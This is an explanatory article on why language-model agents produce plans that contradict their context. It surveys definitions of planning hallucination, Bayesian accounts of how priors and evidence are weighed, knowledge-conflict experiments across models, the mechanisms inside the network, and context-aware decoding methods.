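# Planning hallucination and the dominance of pre-training priors in language-model agents

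## Plans, priors and context in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop of reading observations, choosing an action and reading the result. Companies use such agents to write software, operate websites and handle office errands. An agent usually writes a plan before it acts, and some plans contradict information it has already read. Suppose that on Thursday morning a shop's agent has to get a parcel to a customer by Friday. It has read the shop's notes, which include the line "The courier no longer collects on Thursdays. For next-day delivery, take parcels to the depot before 5 pm." The agent still writes, "I will book this afternoon's collection, so the parcel arrives tomorrow." The plan matches how sending a parcel works in most places, but no courier will come to this shop that afternoon.

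The model's training text may have contained many courier collections and very few shops with this rule, so that the pattern learned from it outweighed the note. At least three other faults could also have produced an equally confident plan and left the parcel on the shelf, and each needs a different repair.

### The loop, the plan and the model

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop step by step. The agent receives only partial observations of its environment's true state, so it maintains a belief state, its current picture of the environment. It uses the belief state and the goal to produce a plan, then turns the plan into an action, often a call to an outside tool such as a booking system. The environment changes, the agent stores a new observation in memory and updates its belief state, and the loop repeats. In many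 agents the belief state is just the text accumulated so far. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), it is a separate record. At each of up to ten steps, the model writes down a probability, the evidence for and against, and its open questions, and this record enters the context along with the latest search result.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a plan from the field of automated planning. A planning task has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a start state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state reached by taking action a in state s. If the action's preconditions do not hold in s, the action is not applicable and γ(s, a) is undefined. A plan a₁, …, a_T is executable if every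 action is applicable when its turn comes, so that each state sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) exists. It is valid if the last state is also in G.

In the parcel case, the start state is a packed parcel in the shop on Thursday morning, and the goal is to have it at the customer's door by Friday. Booking a collection has the precondition that the courier collects that day and the effect that the parcel is on its way. The precondition fails, so the plan is not executable, whereas a trip to the depot before five would be valid. The agent does not have γ, so it plans with its own account of how actions change the environment. Researchers call this account a world model, and it can take the form of words, code or a trained network.

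The language model generates the agent's text from a probability distribution over the next piece of text, P(y | x; θ). Here x is the context, which is everything the model can read when it produces its next output, including instructions, documents, observations and its own earlier text. θ is the weights, the numbers set by training, which stay fixed while the agent works. In pre-training, the long first phase of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and its weights come to encode many expectations about what usually goes with what. The pre-training prior, or "prior" for short, is what the model expects before it reads the context. The context and the weights enter the same computation, and no separate part of the architecture looks up a memory, reads the context and compares the two. Researchers therefore have to infer from experiments how much the prior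 and the context each influence the output.

### What counts as a hallucinated plan

Definitions vary a good deal. Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they arise, which gives five types:

- reasoning hallucinations, which include bad plans;
- execution hallucinations, where the agent picks a non-existent or irrelevant tool or makes up its parameters;
- perception hallucinations, where the agent's observation misrepresents the environment;
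- memorization hallucinations, where the agent relies on outdated or fabricated memories;
- communication hallucinations, where several agents pass false information among themselves.

They define a reasoning hallucination as a plan that seems plausible but is "logically flawed or unsupported". They distinguish between misreading the goal, breaking it into the wrong sub-goals, and generating a bad plan for a sub-goal because the agent misinterprets or misapplies what is available for planning. The parcel plan is an example of the last kind. One cause they list is the agent's tendency to answer overconfidently when a problem lies beyond its knowledge.

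Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, wanted a definition that would support proofs, and theirs leaves plausibility out. They study the recovery of a computer network after an attack. An action counts as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time T left to complete the task, on the assumption that every later action is the best one available:

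E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁]

Their example is an action meant to patch a vulnerability that does not exist. The Thursday booking also fails this test, so both definitions give the same result in the parcel case.

The two definitions disagree in other cases. If the courier had stopped its Thursday collections and told nobody, the booking would still make no progress, so it would count as a hallucination under Hammar and colleagues' definition even though the agent had no reason to doubt that the collection would happen. An agent might also patch a server because of a warning it had invented and by luck close the hole that the attacker used. That action makes progress, so it is not a hallucination under Hammar and colleagues' definition, but it is under Lin and colleagues' because its grounds are fictitious. The drawback of Lin and colleagues' wording is that it is very broad,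 since "logically flawed" also covers plain miscalculation.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to the agent's context, meaning its instructions, interaction history or current observations. Such actions are a subset of wrong actions; others come from missing domain knowledge, flawed planning, or a history that no longer fits into the context. In one of the paper's cases, an agent clicks a button wrongly and the screen stays on a chat with Mike Chen. The agent acts as if it had moved to Mark Johnson's chat and sends Mark's password to Mike. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects further variants from the literature, including wrongly predicting that an action is feasible and interacting with entities that do not exist.

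The most useful definition for comparing cases keeps this focus on the context and applies it to whole plans. A planning hallucination is a plan that an agent asserts to be workable but that relies on objects, rules or effects its context contradicts or does not support. Such a plan is still a hallucination if it happens to work, for example because a van comes by on Thursday. A hedged plan ("if they still collect on Thursdays…") is not a hallucination, because the agent has not asserted that it works. The "does not support" condition is hard to apply because every plan relies on unstated assumptions, such as the depot having a door, and a strict reading would make every plan a hallucination. Someone has to judge which assumptions an agent may fairly take from general knowledge, whereas contradictions are much easier to check.

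The definition does not specify a cause. "Tyranny of the prior" describes one suspected cause, in which expectations from pre-training repeatedly override the context. The phrase is not an established technical term, and there is no agreed test for it.

### How much the evidence should count

To say that a prior has too much influence one needs a standard for the right amount, and Bayes' rule supplies one. Let H be the hypothesis that the courier collects today, as couriers usually do, and H′ the hypothesis that it does not. E is the evidence, here the note. Then:

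P(H | E) / P(H′ | E) = [P(H) / P(H′)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)]^w

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio raised to the power w. The prior odds are the odds before anyone reads the note. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the note is under each hypothesis. A note about cancelled collections is far more probable when the courier has cancelled them, so the ratio here is well below 1. The exponent w is an addition to Bayes' rule that sets how much weight an observer gives the evidence. With w = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An observer with w = 0 ignores the evidence, one with w between 0 and 1 gives it less weight than Bayes' rule does, and one with w above 1 gives it more. In logarithms, the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus w times the log likelihood ratio.

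A strong prior can be useful. The shop's notes do not mention that a parcel needs an address or that the depot requires payment, so the agent has to get both facts from its training. A strong prior also protects against bad context, such as an outdated notice or a web page that someone planted to mislead. Following the prior is an error only when the evidence should have outweighed it. At w = 1, if mistakes in either direction are equally bad, this means that the evidence favours H′ over H by a larger factor than the prior favours H over H′.

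Even a weight below 1 can be correct. Five messages that all copy one notice provide little more evidence than one message, and an observer who multiplies five likelihood ratios counts the notice five times. Murphy puts an exponent on the search results of his forecasting agent for this reason. On 80 questions, the most accurate version of the formula used an exponent of 0.35, although he chose that value using the same questions he scored. That version was still less accurate than the simpler method of letting the model revise its probability in its own words. The formula scored 65.7 and the simpler method 70.4 on an accuracy index where chance scores 50 and perfection 100.

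*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence that language models sometimes behave like the formula. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, up to 128 examples of a character it would not normally play, such as one that agrees with psychopathic statements. Log prior odds plus accumulated evidence predicted the model's answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples N, as N^(1−α). If every example carried the same independent information, this would amount to a w that shrinks as examples accumulate. The answers hardly changed at first and then flipped quickly. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same kind of curve and gives the context length at which the flip comes as N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), where b is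 the prior log-odds, negative for an unlikely hypothesis, and γ here is the strength of the evidence. If α is one half, overturning a prior twice as strong in log-odds takes four times as much context.

A note can shift the odds without changing the plan, so one bad plan doesn't show whether the model's prior was extreme or it gave the note little weight. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to add evidence in steps and measure how fast the output changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*, testing nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 tosses, either one by one or as a count of heads and tails, and then added new tosses. From the shift in the model's prediction, they calculated how many new tosses its old belief was worth. For an ideal observer, the answer is 64 in both forms. For the models, it was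 20 to 53 after the list and 9 to 151 after the count, and the largest came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first worked out the counts and wrote them into its context, the figure was 58 to 67 in either form.

w can therefore vary within a given model. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) describes an attempt to adjust roughly this quantity. Earlier work had found a direction in a model's internal activity that governs whether it relies on context or on memory, but pushing the model along that direction had minimal effect on performance.

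Pre-training priors do not always override context, though the evidence here comes from tasks other than planning. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with deliberately flipped labels and found that large models followed the flipped labels against their usual meaning. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures reliance on a much narrower prior, how common each word is regardless of context. It reports that this reliance falls steeply with model size and fell further in 12 of 13 models after additional training. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated research, includes a diagnostic example of a model relying too little on its prior. After seeing new experimental evidence, the model dropped its strong prior altogether and ended at a probability of 0.51, whereas an explicit Bayesian combination of the two gave 0.74.

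### Four explanations of the same failure

In an override, the note is in the context, but the output follows the prior. Researchers call a contradiction between the context and the model's memory a knowledge conflict. With lost evidence, the agent read the note, perhaps forty steps ago, but the surrounding software has since cut the old text to save space, or the text is still there but no longer affects the output. With uncollected evidence, the note was on the courier's website, but the agent never opened the page. In a search failure, the agent has the facts and the rules right, including those about the depot, but does not look far enough ahead and schedules the depot trip after an errand that ends at six.

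The odds formula distinguishes these four failures. In an override, the likelihood ratio is present, but w is too small or the prior is too extreme. When evidence is lost, a factor that was once in the formula is missing. When evidence was never collected, the factor was never there, so no value of w can help. In a search failure, the odds are correct but the plan is still wrong.

| Explanation | What the log of the run shows | What should repair the plan |
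|---|---|---|
| Override | The note is in the context when the agent plans, and the agent can repeat it if asked | Replacing the familiar service with an invented one under the same rule, so that training supplies no habit |
| Lost evidence | The note appears early in the log and is missing from the context, or lies far back in it | Putting the same note directly before the decision |
| Uncollected evidence | The note appears nowhere, and the agent took no action that would have turned it up | Supplying the observation, or requiring the agent to look first |
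| Search failure | The agent states every relevant fact and rule correctly | Giving those stated rules to a planning program, which finds a valid plan |

Repeating a note just before the decision may also give it more weight against a strong prior, so if repetition fixes the plan, the cause could be either lost evidence or an override by the prior. Testing with the invented service helps separate the two, provided the note stays in its original position. If the plan is then correct, the note was reaching the model all along and the prior caused the error. A method from Zhang and colleagues makes such comparisons practical. They freeze a run immediately before the suspected error and ask for the next action from that fixed context, which would let an experimenter change one line and keep everything else the same.

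Lost evidence is particularly easy to confuse with an override. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that a model with its whole history of questions and answers in context often expresses beliefs inconsistent with those answers, so a model may not be using evidence that is in its context. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) models forgetting by raising the old belief to a power below 1 before each update, which moves the belief towards a uniform distribution. A language model's prior, however, is stored in its weights and does not fade when text drops out of context. An agent that loses its evidence should therefore fall back on that prior, and its plan will look just like one produced by an override.

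The most direct data on uncollected evidence come from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. They wrote 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, each with a hidden formal model, and gave agents some actions that only inspect the state and others that change it. A single inapplicable action ended the episode. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it planned offline from a full description, but no configuration got beyond 40% when acting step by step. Given enough steps, acting step by step cannot be harder, because an agent could request the full description, plan as before and carry out the plan. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failures on solvable tasks were violated preconditions. This suggests uncollected evidence but does not prove it. The tasks were deterministic, so an agent that correctly tracked the effects of its own actions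 would not have needed to look, and some of the failures may be tracking errors. The study used four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and already dated.

The causes also combine, because a strong prior can keep an agent from looking up the evidence that would have corrected it. An agent whose prior makes a Thursday collection nearly certain, for example, has little reason to open the courier's page.

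### Why fluent wording is weak evidence

A plan can have any of the four faults and still read well. Pre-training rewards a model for text that resembles what people write, but a plan's validity depends on the transition function. If the shop's note said "Wednesday" instead of "Thursday", the agent's sentence would read just as well, and the plan it describes would work. The problem is worse for longer plans. If each step of a ten-step plan is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole plan is valid only about 60% of the time, but all ten steps will look reasonable whether or not it is. In an override, the wording may even mislead, because the prior that produced the wrong plan also makes it read naturally, while the sentence about the depot trip sounds odder.

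An agent's explanation may be persuasive but may not reflect the computation behind its answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore based all their measurements on checked plans and actions rather than the models' explanations. The systems recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes. A second language model often replaces checking, but such judges tend to be lenient, and the way a plan is framed affects their judgments. An external verifier, a program outside the model that tests each action's preconditions and then the goal, can establish whether a plan is valid. It needs a correct formal statement of the rules, which nobody has written for most office errands.

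## Documents that contradict what the model remembers

The simplest test for an override uses no tools, plans or long histories. An experimenter picks a fact that a model can state from memory, puts a passage that contradicts it into the context, and asks about the fact. The passage comes just before the question, so the model has neither failed to collect the evidence nor lost it. A search failure is also unlikely, because the answer takes a single step. If the model still gives the remembered answer, the prior is the most likely cause.

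Most of these passages are false. This makes scoring easy, because a model that names London as the capital of Poland almost certainly took the name from the passage, but it also means that a model that follows its context gives a wrong answer. In real use, either the context or the model's memory can be wrong. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final. The model remembers Argentina as the men's football champions, and a user who mentions that Spain won the final wants it to follow the context. If someone has planted a falsehood in the context, the user wants the model to rely on its memory instead. Experiments of this kind measure which source the model follows, but whether it should have followed that source depends on how reliable the context is.

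### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues established the basic method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by replacing the answer to a question in a passage with a different name and leaving the rest unchanged. The seven models they tested ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie and colleagues instead used whole passages of fluent, coherent evidence for the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

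Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference between these two figures to coherence. A passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original answer, and a model can detect the mismatch. In the odds formula, a passage that looks tampered with has a likelihood ratio closer to 1, so giving it less weight is partly reasonable, and the 47% overstates how much models over-rely on memory. The two studies also used different models from different years, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the passages from that of the models.

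Fouilhé and colleagues tested the same 31 open models with both a single false sentence and a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated the same claim. Every model took a larger share of its answers from the context when given the passage than when given the sentence, with a median increase of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57. Some of this gain may come from repetition, because in Pythia, a family of research models, repeating the false sentence once brought the share to between 85% and 97%.

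### The same conflict in three settings

Jeripity Venkata attributes several such disagreements in the literature to researchers having compared three different situations. The May 2026 study tested three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two open ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) on 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of facts about people, books and films. It sorted the questions into three equal tiers by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one flatly stated false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film.

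In Regime 1, the model sees the false sentence and the question without being prompted to recall what it remembers. The framework predicts that the outcome depends on the quality of the document. In Regime 2, the model first answers from memory, and its answer stays in the conversation as its own turn. The next message presents the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagrees, then repeats the question. Here the framework predicts that the outcome depends on how firmly training fixed the fact, which the study approximates by page views. In Regime 3, the instructions specify which source to use, and the framework predicts that the outcome depends on what the task requires.

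The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top tiers, with about 150 questions each. The last column comes from a separate run on 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone: obscure | Document alone: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
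| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When models are given the document alone, they nearly always follow it over what they remember. Across all 450 questions, Claude followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%, and the fame of the fact hardly mattered for four of the five models. These results limit any general claim that priors dominate context.

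Some features of the test, however, make models more likely to follow the document. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no solid memory to override. The question also repeats the document's wording, so a model can answer by copying the name that follows. The parcel agent has to apply the shop's note to a plan without being asked whether the courier collects on Thursdays, which is probably harder and which this experiment does not test. Four models accepted the document almost every time, although it was one bare sentence and hardly a coherent passage. But the experiment did not vary the document's quality, so the predictor for this setting still rests on the contrast between Longpre's passages and Xie's.

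Llama was the exception, and some of its resistance to the false sentences was reasonable. According to one, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. But most of the sentences it resisted contradicted correct answers it had given on its own.

Once the models had answered from memory, a fact's fame began to affect whether they followed the document. Each unit increase in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following it by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, though the effect for Gemini was small and disappears under some ways of counting hedged answers. Memory may become stronger once the model has used it, but the remembered answer is also in the context, so some of the resistance may be a tendency to stay consistent with earlier output. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when the prompt merely told it what it had said,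 but 84.0% of the time when the same answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn. The effect of fame suggests that memory also plays a part, since the model's own answer was present for both famous and obscure facts.

An agent's loop constantly produces this arrangement, because the agent writes a plan, reads an observation, and continues with both in its context. The study did not include agents, but if its results carry over, an agent that commits to a courier collection before reading the note is more likely to stay with it than one that reads the note first.

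Instructions had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models did so every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three commercial models followed the document in only 6% to 12% of cases. They evidently still had the remembered answers, though they almost never gave them when they saw the document without an instruction. Gemini followed the document 96% of the time even after committing to another answer, but readily resisted it when told to. For these three models, relying on the context seems to be a default that an instruction can change. Llama and DeepSeek were much less reliable at obeying the instruction to use their own knowledge.

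Instructions can fail with commercial models too. Jeripity Venkata reports that in an experiment by Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible conflicting document.

### What else shifts the balance

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues published a large reproduction of an experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), using open models of up to 32 billion parameters from four families. In the basic test, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They did the same for 218 countries and added five other kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays.

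Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This is partly because larger models have more to remember. With no conflict in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. The correlation was 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which models above 1.4 billion parameters mostly know, compared with about 0.8 for the other four kinds of fact. By contrast, larger models followed flipped labels more readily in the earlier experiment, but that experiment supplied many examples in the context, while this one usually supplies a single sentence.

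Small changes in wording mattered more than model size. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0% of cases with the standard prompt, but in 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In ordinary text, "of course" tends to introduce something everyone knows, which may be why it brings out the stored fact. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29% to 93% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but lowered it by 39 points in one Ministral model. Fame predicted resistance to the false sentence in 17 of the 31 models and not at all in the largest. Post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and Ministral's Instruct models rely on it more.

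Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that how much a model relies on memory versus context is not a stable property of the model. Their method probably adds to the instability. They fed every model raw text without the chat format that assistants expect. They mostly scored either the first ten tokens of the answer or a direct comparison of two candidate answers, so a reasoning model had no opportunity to reason.

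The wording of a claim also affects how readily models believe it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and gave them to 18 open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Commands to remember the claim and appeals to authority persuaded the models more than average, while "might" and "my brother believes" persuaded them less. The tone one uses with small children was among the most persuasive. Under Bayes' rule, it makes sense to give a brother's opinion less weight than a reference work, but not to believe a claim more because of that tone.

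False sentences written for an experiment poorly represent what agents read. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that tests using such sentences exaggerate how often models reject their context, and that outright contradictions are rare in documents retrieved from real sources. Augenstein's group also found that models more readily gave up facts that never change than facts that change often, the reverse of what one would want. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar pattern in how often editors revise an entry and found none, but that sample was mostly stable facts about creative works.

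### How the two sources meet inside the network

For the sentence about Poland and London, the computation that memory and context share runs roughly as follows:

1. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these vectors one after another. The vector at the last position will determine the next word.
2. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Some of them pick out "London" in the false sentence and add something to the last vector that favours it. Researchers call these copying heads or context heads.
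3. The feed-forward part of each layer works on one position at a time. Once the vector carries the ideas "capital" and "Poland", this part can add something that favours "Warsaw", an association stored in the weights.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible token, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities. Both contributions have gone into the same sum, and the stronger one usually decides the answer.

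An override can arise at either of the two middle steps. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) found both faults and supported the findings with causal tests. Either copying heads fail to retain the context they attended to, or feed-forward layers add so much stored knowledge that it overwrites the context. Both faults produce the same output. To find where in the network the remembered and contextual answers diverge, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. In every model family tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

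Jin and colleagues (2024) identified heads that mainly serve memory and others that mainly serve context. But Li, Chen and Tong (2025), according to Fouilhé and colleagues, found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions is not simply the sum of their separate effects. A head's label therefore describes its behaviour on a particular set of prompts, and switching off a head that recalls facts on one set may have a different effect on another.

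A passage can also interfere with a model's recall without offering a competing answer. Cheng and colleagues (2024), whom Jeripity Venkata cites, found that models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases when any passage preceded the question, even an irrelevant one. An irrelevant passage contains no rival answer to copy, so competition between two answers can't fully explain the effect.

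### The right letters and the wrong word

The prior can also favour an output simply because it is common. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* describes experiments by Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each task has exactly one right answer, and the context contains everything needed to find it. In one, the model has to decode a word by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", it correctly wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then answered "infield", a more common word than "infidel".

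The other tasks were to count a row of identical letters and to form an acronym from the first letters of several words. In counting, the model did well on multiples of ten and got most other lengths wrong every time. The researchers tried several repairs, with these accuracies:

| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Letter shifting | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
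| With an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| After fine-tuning across the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| With steering towards the context | 9.5% | not reported | 3.9% |

The instruction supplies no information about the problem, so the gain in counting and acronyms suggests that the model could already solve many of these cases. Alternatively, the instruction may have led the model to work more carefully.

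To locate the prior, the researchers asked the model to guess the answer before it had seen the coded word, then used the logit lens to check which layers favoured the same guesses on the real task. Each layer tended to track the prior on all questions or on none. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of the task, worked best when it changed only one of the earlier layers. The figures are for the best layer on each task. No answer in the test set had appeared in the training set, so the model could not have memorised the answers. After fine-tuning, counting errors no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead rose with the length of the row, as one would expect if the model were counting but making mistakes.

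The researchers conclude that the model represents the correct answer internally and that the prior steers the output away from it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They also trained probes, small networks that predict an answer from the model's vectors, but the probes' accuracy fell to 0% on answers absent from training. Fine-tuning on 2,000 to 8,000 examples might have taught the model part of the skill. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned it on two tasks where the prior should matter little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. Accuracy improved less, but multiplication may simply be harder to learn. The "infidel" example is more direct evidence, because the model's own text contains the right letters. Agents can similarly state one thing and then do another.

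Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's vectors while it runs. The direction that shifts the model between relying on context and relying on memory did not help here. It came from work on factual conflicts, in which a prompt might say that the capital of France is London. Removing a second direction, which pushes outputs towards frequent words, raised the counting score to 19.8% and lowered the acronym score to 6.7%. The context-memory direction apparently does not control the preference for common words, and "the prior" may cover several mechanisms that need separate fixes.

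### Giving the context more weight

Another approach leaves the network alone and changes how its scores become words. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024), runs the model twice for each token, with the context and without it. Let ℓ_c(y) be the logit of token y with the context and ℓ₀(y) the logit without it. The method then uses:

ℓ_α(y) = ℓ_c(y) + α[ℓ_c(y) − ℓ₀(y)]

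In probabilities, this is p_α(y) ∝ p_c(y) × [p_c(y) / p₀(y)]^α. The ratio in brackets measures how much the context changed the probability of y, and α sets how strongly that change is multiplied in again. At α = 0 the model's probabilities are unchanged.

This amounts to raising the exponent w from the odds formula. Suppose the parcel agent favours a collection over the depot by 20 to 1 without the shop's note and by 2 to 1 with it. The note reduces the odds by a factor of 10, but the agent still favours a collection. At α = 1, decoding applies that factor twice, giving odds of 20 × (1/10)² = 1/5, or 5 to 1 in favour of the depot. If the note had no effect on the scores, the difference would be zero and no value of α would help.

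Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, apply an equivalent formula to instructions. They divide the prompt into a task description T and data D, and say that D induces a strong prior when

δ(p(· | T, D), p(· | D)) ≤ ε

Here δ is the total variation distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and ε is a small threshold. The instruction then makes almost no difference to the output. In one of their examples, the prompt instructs the model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of "23+63". Under that instruction the answer is 2, but the model may add the numbers and answer 8 because the text looks like a familiar sum.

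Their justification treats the model's output as a mixture of two distributions, p_C, which respects the whole context, and p_L, which follows the familiar pattern:

p_M ∝ p_C^γ × p_L^(1−γ)

Solving for the wanted part gives p_C ∝ p_M^(1+α) × p_L^(−α), with α = (1−γ)/γ. In practice γ is unknown, so the user must choose α. Prior-aware decoding approximates p_L by running the model on the data without the instruction. It improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of task and model, with a median gain of 40 percentage points in tasks completed. The eleven models included GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, all of them old by now, and three of the four tasks came from a collection of tasks chosen because larger models had done worse on them.

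Both methods need access to the logits, and setting α too high amplifies noise along with the evidence. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques for improving how models use context, from prompts to interventions inside the network, and found no clear winner.

### When the context is wrong

The decoding formulas amplify the context's effect on the scores, whether the context is right or wrong. In May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because its model had relied on a joke in a forum thread. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) uses this case to introduce a study of the downsides of trusting context more. Its benchmark, GRACE, keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, so that the context is right, wrong, contradictory or missing the answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of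 wrong ones, and an abstention counts as zero.

The study looked at 267 cases in which the context was wrong and Llama-3.1-8B knew the answer without it. Ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of them, context-aware decoding in 47.9%, and AdaCAD in 69.7%. AdaCAD is a variant of context-aware decoding that sets the weight α by how far the model's predictions with and without the context diverge. A large divergence means that the two sources disagree, but not which one is right. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was correct (0.375) or not (0.367). When the context was right, AdaCAD scored highest of the methods tested, with 66.8 against 55.7 for ordinary decoding.

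The argument that follows is simple. Let π be the share of contexts that are right in a given deployment. A method with a fixed rule has an expected score of

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

which is a straight line between its score on right contexts and its score on wrong ones. A reader that follows its context might score +70 and −65, close to what several methods achieved with the larger of the two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It breaks even when 48% of contexts are right. A method that trusts memory does better below some value of π and worse above it. Someone who knows π can choose the better rule for each deployment, so no single fixed rule can be best everywhere.

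Pham Van and Tran therefore make π a setting. Their system asks the model to write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each statement is, and gives every candidate answer a probability P. If the answer comes from the context, the system adjusts the probability from π₀, the share of right contexts in its training data, to the π that the user states:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

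where logit P here means log[P / (1 − P)]. Take an answer with P = 0.6 and π₀ = 0.25. For a source that is right three times in four, the probability rises to 0.93. For a source that is right one time in ten, it falls to 0.33. The system gives an answer only if its probability exceeds one half, so in the second case it would turn to memory or abstain.

With π set to the true share, the system was never significantly below the best fixed method at any mixture of right and wrong contexts, and was up to 26 points above it. Knowing the true share is a considerable advantage, and a shop owner with a folder of notes would not know it. The results were also worse outside the benchmark. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain alterations, the Llama version scored −29.1, while a method that ignores documents and often abstains scored −9.5. Adjusting how much the model trusts documents can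 only help if it has reliable knowledge to use instead. On questions about housing law, where the model knew little, the Qwen version scored 2.0 and an ordinary reader 11.4.

Agents can sometimes recover from false context on their own. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on multi-step questions, corrupted one important tool result, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, mostly without mentioning the contradiction. Later tool results or the agent's prior may have corrected it. However, in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found that tools such as web search made agents severely overconfident, which they attribute to noise in the retrieved information.

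*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested how models respond to context that looks authoritative but cannot settle the question. Twelve models played an analyst whose client asks, for example, whether Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. They could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. They gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when shown only the question, and in 54.0% when also shown a full panel of genuine market indicators. In a separate comparison, they gave a probability in 24.5% of cases with no panel, 37.6% with a real panel, and 36.8% with a panel whose numbers were all invented. Fabricated data thus had about the same effect as real data, though both effects were much smaller than the rise from 6.5% to 54.0%.

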